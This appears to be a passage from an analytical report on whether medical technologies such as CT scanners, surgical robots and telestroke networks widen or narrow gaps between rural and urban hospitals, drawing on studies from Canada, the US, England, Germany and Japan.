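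More than a third of Canadian CT and MRI scanners were over ten years old in 2022–23, the year of the latest survey as of March 2026, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Canada still lags globally on DI study* (2026). That is more than three times the share that European guidelines recommend.

In the United States, the gap in basic CT between large and small hospitals had largely closed by the time newer equipment created another. *The Scope and Distribution of Imaging Services at Critical Access Hospitals* (Khaliq, Nsiah and colleagues, 2014) used survey data on 1,060 critical access hospitals in 45 states. In 56% of the states, every such hospital had some form of CT, but no state had MRI in all of them, or CT with 64 or more slices in all of them. A single hospital without a scanner is enough to exclude its state, so the 56% figure is compatible with 95% of hospitals having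 CT. Small hospitals can also arrange scans elsewhere. MRI availability rose the most when the researchers counted services available through a hospital's network or an outside partner, according to Health Imaging's *Availability of imaging services scarce at critical access hospitals*.

More recent figures from Wisconsin show a similar difference between CT and MRI. For *Comparing Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Computed Tomography Machine Accessibility*, Burdorf, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) telephoned the state's hospitals. Seven of the 46 rural counties had no hospital with a CT scanner, and 19 had none with an MRI scanner. Among the 26 urban counties, two lacked CT and five lacked MRI. Of the 24 counties without their own MRI, 14 used a mobile scanner. Mobile service ranged from two days a week to once every two weeks, so it suits planned scans much better than emergencies.

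In the same survey, rural Wisconsin had one CT scanner for every 18,551 people, compared with one for every 29,011 in urban counties, so rural residents had more scanners per person. But each rural scanner covered 407 square miles, compared with 216 for an urban one, and distance matters more to a stroke patient than the number of scanners per person.

A small hospital that has caught up on basic CT can still be behind on 64-slice CT. This is equally consistent with the steady lag in Skinner and Staiger's model and with a lag that compounds. To distinguish them, researchers would have to follow the same hospitals through several generations of scanners and see whether the hospitals waited longer for each generation than for the one before.

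### Deaths after a stroke

Stroke is a good test of whether access to scanners improves outcomes, because doctors need a brain scan before they can choose a treatment. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, but bleeding causes some, and a drug that dissolves clots can make bleeding fatal. Canadian guidelines therefore call for immediate imaging of patients who might be eligible for such treatment.

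A rural hospital without a CT scanner has to send patients elsewhere for a scan. Emergency Care BC's *How long is too long for emergent CT imaging in rural communities* describes a year of transfers from a hospital in Golden, British Columbia. Many of these patients received CT scans, and those who needed one urgently faced long delays. In both Quebec and Ontario, more than 40% of rural hospitals were over 300 km from a top-level trauma centre.

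Fleet and colleagues' 2018 study compared deaths in hospital within 30 days of admission for a stroke. The rates below are deaths per 100 patients, adjusted for age, sex, type of stroke and some earlier illnesses, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Year | Rural hospitals | Urban academic hospitals | Canadian average | Rural minus urban | Rural divided by urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
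| 2007 | 21.04 (18.8–23.3) | 16.78 (15.6–18.0) | 17.7 | 4.26 | 1.25 |
| 2008 | 18.26 (16.2–20.4) | 16.11 (14.5–17.7) | 16.9 | 2.15 | 1.13 |
| 2009 | 19.71 (17.4–22.1) | 15.86 (14.4–17.4) | 16.0 | 3.85 | 1.24 |
| 2010 | 19.79 (17.3–22.3) | 14.77 (13.4–16.1) | 15.0 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| 2011 | 19.73 (17.3–22.2) | 14.11 (12.8–15.4) | 14.7 | 5.62 | 1.40 |

Rural death rates were above the national average every year, although the 2008 difference could be due to chance. The gap between rural and urban hospitals was 1.4 points wider in 2011 than in 2007, and it was also wider as a ratio. This is weak evidence of divergence, because each rural average is uncertain by more than two points either way. The group of rural hospitals with published rates also changed from year to year, ranging from 118 to 138 hospitals.

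Rates at individual small hospitals are even less certain. In a hospital that treats ten stroke patients a year, one more death raises the rate by ten percentage points. Canada's health statistics agency does not publish rates for hospitals with fewer than five cases, and it classed more than 80% of the published rural rates as potentially unstable. 101 of the 286 rural hospitals had no published rate in any of the five years. Hospitals without a rate in a given year were smaller and less likely to have CT, so the true rural death rate may have been higher.

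The study also could not show how much of the gap was due to missing scanners, because it had no data on how long patients waited for treatment and did not adjust for whether their hospital had CT, intensive care or specialists. Its urban group included only academic trauma centres, not ordinary city hospitals. Fleet and colleagues also cite a study of Ontario residents in which rural patients were less likely to get a brain scan within 24 hours, be treated in a stroke unit or see a neurologist, and any of these differences could raise the risk of death.

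Evidence from Quebec gives little sign that CT alone closes the gap. Averaged over the five years in the table, the rural death rate was 27% higher than the urban one. Most rural emergency departments in Quebec have CT, yet research cited in a 2026 study by Fleet and colleagues found that stroke mortality in the province was 25% higher in rural areas. The two figures come from different comparisons, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

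The US evidence is similar. In a 2012 study that Fleet and colleagues cite, Lichtman and colleagues found higher 30-day mortality after a stroke at critical access hospitals than at other hospitals, even though nearly all critical access hospitals had CT. The difference might have been larger without those scanners. But a scan helps only if someone can interpret it and the hospital can act on the result, with its own stroke team, a remote specialist or a quick transfer.

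Rural hospitals have often lacked those complements. In the US region studied in the early 1990s, radiologists were available to rural hospitals on only 46% of days, and 24 hospitals lost all their radiology services in three years while 12 gained at least a weekly service. In the 2026 study, a doctor in rural Quebec reported that staff used CT for suspected appendicitis when no radiologist was there to perform an ultrasound. The CT scans exposed patients to more radiation than ultrasound would have.

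Fleet and colleagues also cite studies from the United States and China in which the gap in stroke deaths between rural and urban areas grew. They attribute this to advanced stroke care improving faster in cities. Stroke deaths also depend on how many people have strokes, so hospitals may account for only part of the change. City hospitals could have improved faster because of their early experience, which would be compounding, or because new treatments required specialists that rural hospitals had never had.

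## Robotic surgery and the movement of patients

Unlike most heart attack patients, a man who needs his prostate removed can choose a hospital in advance. If he prefers one with a surgical robot, hospitals without a robot lose a patient. Research on robots can therefore test whether inequality compounds because leading hospitals grow by taking patients from their rivals, which research on scanners mostly cannot do.

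A surgeon controls a surgical robot from a console, using joysticks and pedals. Mechanical arms repeat the surgeon's movements through small cuts, while the system filters out hand tremor. In ordinary keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), the surgeon holds long instruments directly. The prostate is hard to reach that way, so most surgeons used to remove it through one large cut. US regulators approved the da Vinci robot, made by the Californian company Intuitive, in 2000. By 2018, surgeons in England used robots for 88% of prostate removals, according to Ashtari Tafti's *Technology, Skills, and Performance* (2024).

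A da Vinci surgical robot costs $0.5 million to $2.5 million, plus up to $190,000 a year for servicing. Hospitals also pay for instruments and for training surgeons and nurses. If a hospital pays $2 million for a robot that lasts ten years and $190,000 a year for servicing, its fixed cost is $390,000 a year. That is $7,800 per operation at 50 operations a year, or $1,300 at 300.

Estimates for knee replacement show the same pattern. *Access to robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty varies significantly by race/ethnicity* (Schmerler, Bergstein et al., 2025) cites a cost per robotic case of $92,823 at low-volume hospitals and $25,730 at high-volume ones, where conventional surgery costs $25,113. It also cites estimates that a surgeon needs 6 to 20 robotic cases to achieve consistent results. A surgeon can complete 20 cases in under five months at one a week, but needs 20 months at one a month.

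These costs and learning times suggest how an early purchase could reinforce itself:

1. A hospital buys a robot before its rivals.
2. The robot attracts patients, and surgeons who want to work with it.
3. The extra operations give surgeons practice and spread the fixed cost over more patients.
4. Better results and higher income help the hospital buy its next machine.
5. Rivals lose patients, practice and income, so they put off buying a robot or stop operating.

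### Prostate surgery in England

Patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) can choose any of its hospitals at no extra charge. In *Effect of patient choice and hospital competition on service configuration and technology*, Aggarwal, Lewis and colleagues (2017) studied 19,256 men who had their prostates removed between 2010 and 2014. For each of 65 surgical centres, they compared the number of men treated with the number expected if every man had gone to his nearest centre. Some centres performed 400 to 500 more operations than expected over the five years, and others about 200 fewer.

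Of the 12 centres with established robotic programmes in 2010, ten gained patients and two lost them. Of the other 53, 13 gained patients and 35 lost them. The ten centres that stopped performing the operation during the study had all lost patients, and none had a robot.

The pattern fits the loop, but the closures are weaker evidence than they look. None of the 12 early robotic centres closed, but if the ten closures had been random, that would still have happened about one time in nine. A hospital that expects to close its service also has little reason to buy a robot for it. *Simulating the impact of centralization of prostate cancer surgery services on travel burden and equity* attributes the closures partly to coordination between specialist centres in each region. The early robotic centres may also have had famous surgeons who would have attracted patients without a robot.

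Most rivals eventually got robots too. Of the original 65 centres, 42 (65%) had robots by 2017, 16 had closed and seven were still operating without one. Among the centres that survived, 86% had a robot. Patients' access improved more steadily. Ashtari Tafti calculates that the average extra distance patients had to travel to reach a hospital with a robot, compared with their nearest hospital, fell from 61 km in 2007 to 7 km in 2017.

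### New operations or other hospitals' patients

In the United States, prostate removals shifted toward hospitals that acquired a surgical robot. Between 2001 and 2005, the annual number of these operations at 554 hospitals in seven states fell slightly, from 14,801 to 14,420. It rose by an average of 29.1 at the 67 hospitals that acquired a robot and fell by an average of 4.8 at the others. In total, the robot owners gained about 1,950 operations a year and the rest lost about 2,340. This is consistent with patients moving from one group to the other, but the owners may already have been growing.

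*Technology Adoption and Market Allocation* (Horn, Sacarny and Zhou, 2021) compares changes over time at hospitals that bought robots with changes at hospitals that had not, using Medicare records from 2,261 hospitals between 1998 and 2015. The two groups' surgical volumes had followed similar trends before the purchase. Afterwards, hospitals with a robot performed on average about twice as many prostate removals as they otherwise would have. This was only 7.6 more a year at the average hospital, because most hospitals perform few of these operations on Medicare patients.

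To see whether the extra patients came from competitors, Horn and colleagues repeated the analysis for whole regions. If every hospital in a region bought a robot, the number of operations in the region would rise by about 40%. Robots therefore led to operations that would not otherwise have taken place, but this increase was too small to explain all of a single adopter's growth. The rest probably came from competitors. Medicare hospital stays for prostate removal also fell by 32% over the period, so hospitals without robots were losing patients from a shrinking total.

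Admissions for prostate cancer were about 19% higher in the year a hospital bought its robot and roughly double from the third year on. This pattern could reflect compounding, or a single move to a higher level that took a few years because referring doctors were slow to change their habits. The study combines all years from the third onwards, so it does not show whether the lead kept growing.

Horn and colleagues also tested whether robots moved patients towards larger hospitals, busier hospitals and teaching hospitals. The estimates were in that direction, but all of them could be due to chance. A robot could strengthen a dominant hospital or help a smaller one compete with it.

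Competition also sped up the spread of robots. In *Are hospitals “keeping up with the Joneses”?*, Li, Gail and colleagues found that, in the same seven states, a hospital's odds of buying a robot were 71% higher if its nearest neighbour had one. German hospitals did the opposite with scanners. Fear of losing patients can therefore lead a hospital without the technology to buy it sooner, if it can afford the machine.

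### Small hospitals that bought robots

In Germany, the gain from a surgical robot depended on a hospital's size. *Robotic-assisted surgery for prostatectomy* (Kuklinski, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) followed 607 hospitals from 2006 to 2018 and compared the number of prostate removals at each hospital with its own earlier number, allowing for national trends. Large hospitals bought robots first, but prostate removals grew most in percentage terms at small ones.

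| Prostate removals a year | Share with a robot in 2010 | Growth in operations linked to having a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 1% | 178% |
| 51–150 | 11% | 58% |
| 151–300 | 33% | 59% |
| More than 300 | 83% | 35% (could be due to chance) |

(The growth figures group hospitals by their volume when they entered the data.)

Suppose one hospital performs 200 operations a year and another performs 30, a ratio of 6.7. If the larger hospital buys a robot and its volume grows by 59%, to 318, the ratio rises to 10.6. If the smaller one then buys a robot and its volume grows by 178%, to 83, the ratio falls to 3.8, lower than at the start. If the smaller one never buys a robot, the ratio stays at 10.6.

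Most small hospitals had not bought a robot, and surgery became more concentrated. Hospitals with more than 300 operations a year raised their share of the national total from 16% in 2006 to 31% in 2018, while the share of those with 51 to 150 fell from 46% to 29%. The smallest hospitals' share rose from 15% to 20%, perhaps because some medium-sized hospitals had shrunk into that group. Some hospitals may have bought robots as part of a wider expansion of their urology departments, so the growth figures probably overstate the robots' effect.

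Kuklinski and colleagues also studied the hospital choices of 4,614 German patients in 2015. Patients were willing to travel about 22% longer than the average 34-minute journey, or seven or eight more minutes, to reach a hospital with a robot. The measured quality of a hospital's results had no clear influence on their choice.

There is much less evidence that surgeons move too. Kuklinski and colleagues suggest that robots help hospitals recruit surgeons because they are less tiring to operate with, especially in long operations, but they counted operations and did not track surgeons between employers. It is also uncertain whether income from robotic surgery helps hospitals buy their next robot. Medicare pays the same for robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery, although the robotic version costs hospitals about 13% more on average. Horn and colleagues note that a heavily used robot can still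 be profitable, but they did not examine whether the profits paid for later machines.

### Practice, selection and surgeons' skill

Hospitals that perform more operations of a given kind tend to have better results, so health authorities in Europe and North America have concentrated cancer surgery in fewer centres. Among 43,475 US patients who had one type of robotic operation, those at high-volume hospitals had 14% lower odds of a major complication, after adjustment for patients' risk. Their stays also cost about $2,000 less, but they were as likely as other patients to return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers used the relationship between volume and complications to decide what counted as high volume, which may exaggerate the difference.

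Busier hospitals may have better outcomes because they get more practice. It is also possible that good hospitals attract more patients, or that busy hospitals treat healthier people. Horn and colleagues found that the additional men who had prostate surgery at a hospital with a new robot were about four years younger than its existing patients and appeared healthier.

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 men a year and ten have complications. It then buys a robot, which attracts another 100 men a year. They are younger and fitter, and only five have complications. The hospital's complication rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though its surgeons are no better. The rate rises at the hospital that would otherwise have treated these men, because its remaining patients are older and less fit. Adjusting for age and recorded illness removes only part of this effect, because records miss much of what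 makes a patient fit for surgery.

It is unclear how much of the volume effect is due to selection. To measure this, researchers would need changes in volume unrelated to quality or patients' health, such as those caused when officials close a neighbouring unit for administrative reasons. Volume is also not the only influence on outcomes. *Impact of patient choice and hospital competition on patient outcomes after rectal cancer surgery* cites earlier research in which men who had prostate surgery in areas with more hospital competition were less likely to return as emergencies within 30 days, regardless of how many operations their hospital performed.

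Surgeons use the robot more on healthier patients, a related selection problem that Ashtari Tafti's working paper addresses by comparing men who lived at different distances from a hospital with a robot. The comparison assumes that distance is unrelated to how much a man would benefit from robotic surgery. As a check, the paper found that distance did not predict deaths among heart attack patients, whom a robot cannot help. The robot reduced complications by about 10 percentage points and shortened hospital stays by about 45%.

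Robotic surgery helped the weaker surgeons' patients most. Ashtari Tafti divided surgeons into a stronger and a weaker half by their complication rates before robots arrived. The weaker half's patients had complications five to six percentage points more often with traditional methods, but the difference almost disappeared with the robot. Ashtari Tafti compares this with studies of generative AI in which less skilled workers gained most. But the weaker surgeons used the robot less, which limited the benefit.

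These results conflict with reviews of randomised trials, cited by Horn and colleagues, that found similar outcomes for open, keyhole and robotic prostate surgery. Ashtari Tafti argues that small trials with selected participants can miss benefits that vary with surgeons' skill. If trials mostly recruit skilled surgeons, they would find little benefit even if the robot greatly helps less skilled ones. The distance method also has a weakness, because a hospital that buys a robot may improve its aftercare in the same year.

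### Which patients get robotic operations

Access can also become more unequal between groups of patients. *Disparities in robot utilization in colorectal surgery* (Donaldson, Jochum and colleagues, 2026) examined 125,776 US operations to remove part or all of the colon or rectum between 2013 and 2020. In 2014, White patients' odds of having a robotic operation were 1.51 times those of non-White patients. The ratio peaked at 2.03 in 2019 and was 1.96 in 2020.

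The reason for the increase is uncertain. When Donaldson and colleagues compared each racial group with White patients year by year, the only consistent difference was for patients whose race was unknown or not reported. The increase may partly reflect which hospitals record race and which own robots. The study did not compare hospitals, so it does not show that those with robots gained a larger advantage over those without.

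A racial gap in robotic knee replacement also appeared as the procedure spread. Schmerler and colleagues report that Black patients' odds of getting it in 2022 were 35% lower than White patients', and they cite a study of 2008 to 2015 that found no racial difference. They suggest that Black patients more often go to low-volume hospitals, where a robot is hard to justify, but their data did not include hospital volume.

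US hospitals did not reserve robots for privately insured patients, even though private insurers pay them an average of 224% of Medicare's rates. Bonner, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients and Medicare*, examined hernia repairs and bowel operations on 2.3 million people. The share of operations done robotically rose from 0.5% in 2010 to 11.9% in 2018 for Medicare patients, and from 0.3% to 9.2% for privately insured patients.

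That comparison leaves out the people with the worst coverage. In *Disparities in access to and outcomes of minimally invasive surgery*, Johnson, Fazal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 US studies of keyhole surgery, with or without a robot. Overall, uninsured patients and those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, were less likely to get keyhole surgery than privately insured patients.

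Japan's national health insurance began to cover robotic rectal surgery in 2018, and use rose quickly. In *Contemporary Regional Disparities in Robotic‐Assisted Rectal Resection in Japan*, Ohta, Yamada and colleagues (2026) found that surgeons used robots for a median of 29.3% of these operations in the most densely populated quarter of prefectures in 2023, compared with 19.0% in the least densely populated quarter. This difference could be due to chance, but across all 47 prefectures, use rose with population density. They estimated that the odds of an operation being robotic were about 26% higher in a prefecture ten times as densely populated as another. Rural patients may lack access, or their doctors may sensibly send them to experienced urban centres. The regional comparison covers only 2023, so it does not show whether the gap was growing.

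### Operations where the robot helps

Unequal access to a technology harms patients' results only if the technology works better than the alternative. The randomised trials have not shown that robotic surgery does so for prostate removal. In knee replacement, robots help surgeons position the implant more accurately, but studies cited by Schmerler and colleagues found no difference in complications or early repeat operations.

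The case is stronger for rectal cancer, where the surgeon works deep in a narrow pelvis. But in the first large trial, ROLARR, surgeons using the robot had to switch to open surgery only somewhat less often than those using ordinary keyhole methods, and the difference could have been due to chance. In the later REAL trial in China, patients had better short-term results and urinary function after robotic surgery. Ohta and colleagues report that recent studies found fewer local recurrences and longer survival without disease.

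Donaldson and colleagues found 14% lower odds of complications after robotic bowel surgery than after other methods, although patients were more likely to need another operation. The researchers could not adjust for how advanced a patient's cancer was, so surgeons may have chosen the robot for easier cases.

The size of an outcome gap depends on how much a technology helps and how much its use differs. Suppose a robot prevents a complication in five of every 100 rectal surgery patients. If urban hospitals use it for 29% of operations and rural ones for 19%, rural patients would have about one more complication per 200 operations. It is unknown whether such a gap exists in the United States, since Johnson and colleagues found no study that compared the results of keyhole or robotic surgery between urban and rural patients. Intuitive employs at least one member of the review team.

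Unequal access to surgical robots can shift patients between hospitals even if the robots don't improve patients' results. Patients can see that a hospital has a robot, and hospitals advertise it, but the quality of surgery is hard to judge from outside. *Association of Quality and Technology With Patient Mobility for Colorectal Cancer Surgery* (Aggarwal, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that English rectal cancer patients' odds of choosing a hospital were 43% higher if it offered robotic surgery. Lower published death rates after bowel cancer surgery did not attract them. Older and poorer patients were less willing to travel, so a hospital that loses younger and richer patients may be left with those who are harder to treat. A hospital that advertised a frontier AI model could attract patients in the same way, whether or not the model improved their care.

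The NHS pays hospitals a fixed price per operation, so a hospital that loses these patients also loses income. The NHS also expects each prostate surgery centre to perform a minimum number of operations a year. Suppose the minimum is 80, two hospitals perform 100 each, and a robot makes no difference to results. One hospital buys a robot and attracts 30 of the other's patients, leaving the other with 70. If the second hospital quickly buys its own robot, it may win those patients back, but both hospitals will then have paid for robots that don't improve results. If it waits until officials have closed its service, the first hospital can take the remaining 70 patients as well.

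## Telemedicine and hospitals without specialists

Telemedicine, the practice of medicine at a distance, lets a small hospital use specialists it could not afford to employ. A specialist on video calls can help patients at many hospitals in one day, whereas a surgical robot helps only the patients who travel to it.

Borrowing specialists saves a hospital the most when it must always have one available but seldom needs one. Suppose a hospital sees 80 stroke patients a year. Providing cover around the clock takes about five neurologists. If each costs $400,000 a year, the hospital pays $25,000 per stroke patient. If 20 such hospitals share the five neurologists, the cost falls to $1,250 per patient, and the five together still get only four or five calls a day. Adding another hospital costs little more than a video link. Large hospitals with access to restricted AI models could similarly use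 them on behalf of small hospitals, for example to check their software for flaws, if the supplier's terms allowed it.

### Remote stroke consultation

Telestroke networks share neurologists like this. A large hospital (the hub) or a company advises smaller hospitals (the spokes):

1. A patient with sudden weakness or slurred speech arrives at a spoke that has no neurologist. Staff call the network and take a CT scan to check for bleeding.
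2. The neurologist examines the patient by video, with help from staff at the bedside, and looks at the scan.
3. The neurologist advises whether to give alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots. If the answer is yes, the local doctor gives it.
4. The doctors decide whether the patient can stay or should go to a larger hospital, for instance for a thrombectomy, in which a specialist pulls the clot out through a thin tube.

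Stroke treatment is urgent because a large untreated stroke kills up to 1.9 million neurons a minute, as Janßen, Pardey and colleagues (2024) note in *Support by telestroke networks is associated with increased intravenous thrombolysis*. A hospital that relies on remote stroke specialists also needs its own CT scanner, which most rural Canadian hospitals lacked.

Wilcock, Schwamm and colleagues (2021), in *Reperfusion Treatment and Stroke Outcomes in Hospitals With Telestroke Capacity*, matched 76,636 US Medicare patients treated at 643 telestroke hospitals between 2008 and 2017 with similar patients at similar hospitals that had no telestroke. None of the hospitals had stroke experts of their own. At the telestroke hospitals, 6.8% of patients received alteplase or a thrombectomy, compared with 6.0% at the others, and 13.1% died within 30 days, compared with 13.6%. Treatment increased most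 among rural residents, among people aged 85 or over, and at the hospitals with the fewest stroke patients, whereas compounding would require the more experienced hospitals to gain more.

The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on treatment. The percentages imply about 600 more treated patients and 380 fewer deaths at the telestroke hospitals. Treatment could hardly have prevented nearly two deaths for every three additional patients treated. Neurologists may have improved other parts of the patients' care, or the telestroke hospitals may already have been better in ways that the matching did not account for. The difference also faded. The limbic's *Time to ramp up telestroke roll out* reports that after 180 days the risk of death was only 2% lower at telestroke hospitals, which could be due to chance. *Telestroke strategies to enhance acute stroke management in rural settings*,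 a review of earlier studies, found little or no effect on deaths in hospital, although the evidence was of low quality.

Remote advice may also be slower than having a neurologist in the building. *Telestroke systems and thrombolysis decisions* reports that, in a study led by Brian Stamm using one state's stroke registry, telestroke patients had 61% higher odds of receiving a clot-dissolving drug than other patients. But their odds of receiving it within an hour of arrival were 44% lower, according to the University of Michigan's *Telestroke patients more likely to receive treatment, but with greater delays*. Rural hospitals used telestroke more often than others, so the delay may partly reflect other differences between hospitals.

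### Training local clinicians by video

In a telestroke network, the expertise stays with the neurologist, and every new patient needs another call. Project ECHO (Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes) instead trains local clinicians to do the specialist's work. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist at the University of New Mexico, started it in 2003 for hepatitis C, a viral liver infection. Patients in remote areas could wait up to six months and travel up to 250 miles to see a specialist, according to *Association of the Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes Project* (Tran, Feldman and colleagues, 2021).

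The article *Project ECHO* describes how the training works:

1. Specialists at the hub hold regular video sessions with clinicians at many sites.
2. A local clinician presents a patient's case, and the specialists and other clinicians suggest a treatment. The specialists also give short lessons.
3. The local clinician treats the patient and remains responsible for them, asking for more advice in later sessions if necessary.
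4. As the clinician gains skill and confidence, they need less help.

Arora, Thornton and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes of treatment for hepatitis C virus infection by primary care providers*, followed 407 previously untreated patients. The university clinic treated 146 of them, and clinicians at 21 ECHO sites in rural areas and prisons treated 261. Treatment cleared the virus in 57.5% of the clinic's patients and 58.2% of the ECHO patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is from 9.2 points in the clinic's favour to 10.7 points in the ECHO sites' favour, so the study rules out a large disadvantage for ECHO patients but not a moderate one.

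The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed. Serious adverse events occurred in 13.7% of the clinic's patients and 6.9% of those at ECHO sites. Local clinicians are unlikely to have been twice as safe as specialists, so the clinic may have treated sicker people, which could also have lowered its cure rate. Even if ECHO's true cure rate was a few points lower, patients who would otherwise have gone untreated were much better off.

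Newer hepatitis C drugs, introduced from late 2013, made the local clinician's job easier because they cure more than 90% of patients with one pill a day for 8 to 12 weeks. Only 27% of the 267,908 Medicare patients in Tran and colleagues' national study started taking them between 2014 and 2017. For every 100 more clinicians in a state who had attended ECHO's hepatitis C sessions, a patient's odds of starting the drugs were 9% higher. The estimated effect was 1.21 percentage points in counties with few specialists and 0.57 points in counties with many. The effect did not clearly differ between rural and urban patients, which suggests that ECHO helps most where specialists are scarce, whether or not the area is rural.

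ECHO is free for clinicians, but its use has been very uneven. By 2017, the hepatitis C sessions had recorded 3,008 attendees from New Mexico, 746 from Washington state and one each from North Carolina and Mississippi. The totals add up yearly counts, so they may include some people more than once. Clinicians still have to give up time for the sessions and may not hear about a programme that has no hub nearby.

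### Which hospitals adopted telestroke

The small hospitals most likely to benefit from telestroke were the least likely to have it. Zachrison, Cash and colleagues (2022) found in *Estimated Population Access to Acute Stroke and Telestroke Centers in the US* that 45% of US emergency departments had telestroke in 2019. The share was 36% among departments outside certified stroke centres and 63% at hospitals with the most basic stroke certification.

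Telestroke still brought expertise closer to many people. About 91% of Americans lived within an hour of a stroke centre by ambulance. Including telestroke hospitals raised the share to 96%, adding about 15 million people. Another 13 million had neither within an hour, but 60% of them could reach an ordinary emergency department in that time, so adding telestroke there would give them access.

*Telestroke Adoption Among Community Hospitals in North Carolina* found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to adopt telestroke. Early buyers of 64-slice CT scanners also tended to have higher margins.

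The gap between rural and urban hospitals remained in 2023. Yan, Maguire and Chen (2025), in *Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption*, used a survey of about 3,000 US hospitals to compare their telehealth services:

| Telehealth service | Metropolitan hospitals | Hospitals in smaller towns | Rural hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations and office visits | 62% | 66% | 64% |
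| Stroke care | 58% | 45% | 29% |
| Psychiatric and addiction treatment | 35% | 22% | 17% |
| Intensive care | 21% | 18% | 7% |
| Home monitoring after discharge | 23% | 14% | 7% |

Rural hospitals had caught up with metropolitan ones on ordinary consultations but not on specialist care, where they have the most to gain from outside expertise. Some metropolitan hospitals may have reported advice they gave rather than received, so the stroke figures may overstate the gap in access to advice.

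On average, rural hospitals had 0.99 fewer of the eight services in the survey than metropolitan hospitals. The difference fell to 0.24 after Yan and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, teaching status and membership in a hospital system. Most of the rural disadvantage was therefore associated with these characteristics, particularly size, rather than with location.

The gap between metropolitan and rural hospitals in offering intensive care by telehealth narrowed from 35 percentage points in 2018 to 14 in 2023, but this is weak evidence that rural hospitals are catching up. A 35-point gap means that at least 35% of metropolitan hospitals offered the service in 2018. Only 21% did in 2023, so at least two-thirds of the narrowing came from a fall among metropolitan hospitals. Differences in which hospitals answered the survey could explain some of that fall. Also, 64 rural hospitals closed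 between 2018 and 2023, often those least able to invest, so figures for the remaining hospitals probably overstate rural progress.

North Carolina's records go back further and show that, as with CT scanners, hospitals nearly closed one gap while another opened. *Statewide availability of acute stroke treatment services and programs* (2023) reports that the share of hospitals offering alteplase rose from 69% in 2008 to 99% in 2020–21. By then, 81% of hospitals outside the most specialised group used telestroke. But only 29% of urban and suburban hospitals offered thrombectomy, the newer treatment, and no hospitals elsewhere did.

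The share of North Carolina hospitals with a neurologist on staff fell from about 55% to 21%. Hospitals may have stopped employing neurologists because telestroke could replace them, or adopted telestroke because they could not find any. Either way, a hospital without a neurologist has fewer alternatives if its telestroke network closes or raises its fees.

### Payment and the expansion of 2020

Most telemedicine projects before 2012 ended when their research funding ran out. Teleradiology, in which radiologists read scans taken elsewhere, was the exception, and two-thirds of US radiology practices used it by 2003. Zanaboni and Wootton give several reasons for its success, including that it saved money and that insurers had set specific payments for it.

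Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Medicare paid for most telehealth only if the patient was in a rural area and at a medical facility. In 2020, temporary waivers let it pay wherever the patient was. Rural patients no longer had to travel to a clinic for a video appointment, and telehealth use in rural communities rose and stayed higher. The waivers also gave access to city residents, whom the old rules had mostly excluded, so they could increase rural use without narrowing the gap between rural and urban patients.

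The waivers are still temporary. They lapsed at the end of January 2026, and Congress restored them retroactively until 31 December 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. The law, which President Trump signed on 3 February, lets patients keep receiving telehealth in any location, according to Palma's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*. A hospital that buys equipment in December 2026 can therefore count on these payments for only about a year.

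Payment for remote monitoring, in which patients use devices at home to send readings to clinicians, is also uncertain. Traditional Medicare's spending on it rose from $6.8 million in 2019 to $194.5 million in 2023, although rural residents used it less than urban ones. In October, Zionts (2026) reported in *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* that a proposed federal rule could sharply reduce access, and that critics said the services had too little oversight. Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* that, after protests from the virtual care industry, the government delayed the end of payments for monitoring by outside companies until 2029. Small hospitals without staff to watch the readings would probably depend most on these companies.

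Telehealth at home also requires a good internet connection and some skill with computers. About a third of rural US residents had no high-speed internet at home in 2021. Research that Yan and colleagues cite found that active users of patient portals, websites where people can see their medical records, were disproportionately affluent, middle-aged white women. Doctors were also less likely to offer portals to rural patients. Services without interpreters are harder to use for people who speak little English. Telestroke avoids much of this because the hospital supplies the connection and its staff operate the equipment. Hospitals can therefore become more equal in the telehealth they offer while home services still leave out older, poorer or badly connected patients.

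### Staff who can act on the advice

Buying telemedicine equipment does not ensure that anyone uses it. Malaysia invested $5.5 million in a national telemedicine system, but its health professionals handled only a few hundred cases before the project went back for replanning. In *Evaluation of the experience of spoke hospitals*, a small survey of one telestroke network in the north-eastern United States, the most common barrier was that some staff were unfamiliar or uncomfortable with the technology. Ten hospitals, about two-thirds of those that answered, reported this problem.

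Good organisation at the spoke hospital can save time after the neurologist has given advice. In another study of telestroke, hospitals with neither a stroke coordinator nor stroke certification took 81 minutes after a patient arrived to give the clot-dissolving drug. Hospitals with one or both took about an hour. The difference was larger among small and rural hospitals. Better-run hospitals may be more likely to have coordinators, so hiring one might not save the full 20 minutes. Even so, a network that supplies only a neurologist leaves much of the work to local staff, and the hospitals with the fewest staff may benefit least.

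### Whether the hub gains the patients

A hub could use its telestroke network to attract patients, because its neurologists advise on transfers and local doctors may prefer to send patients to specialists they know. If spokes lost patients and income this way, telestroke could strengthen the hub, just as robots may have strengthened some English hospitals.

The best evidence so far does not show this happening. *Association of Hospital Telestroke Adoption With Changes in Initial Hospital Presentation* (Zachrison, Richard and colleagues, 2021) compared 593 US hospitals that adopted telestroke with 593 similar hospitals that did not, from two years before adoption to two years after. The average number of stroke patients fell by 3.3 a year in both groups. The share of patients transferred rose by nearly the same amount in both, from 5.7% to 6.8% at telestroke hospitals and from 4.8% to 5.8%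 at the others.

Telestroke hospitals as a whole also did not start sending patients to larger hospitals. Those already certified as primary stroke centres did, compared with similar centres without telestroke, but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. The study measured the receiving hospital's size but not whether it was the hub, so a hub could have gained patients from an equally large rival undetected. Two years may also be too short for referral habits to change.

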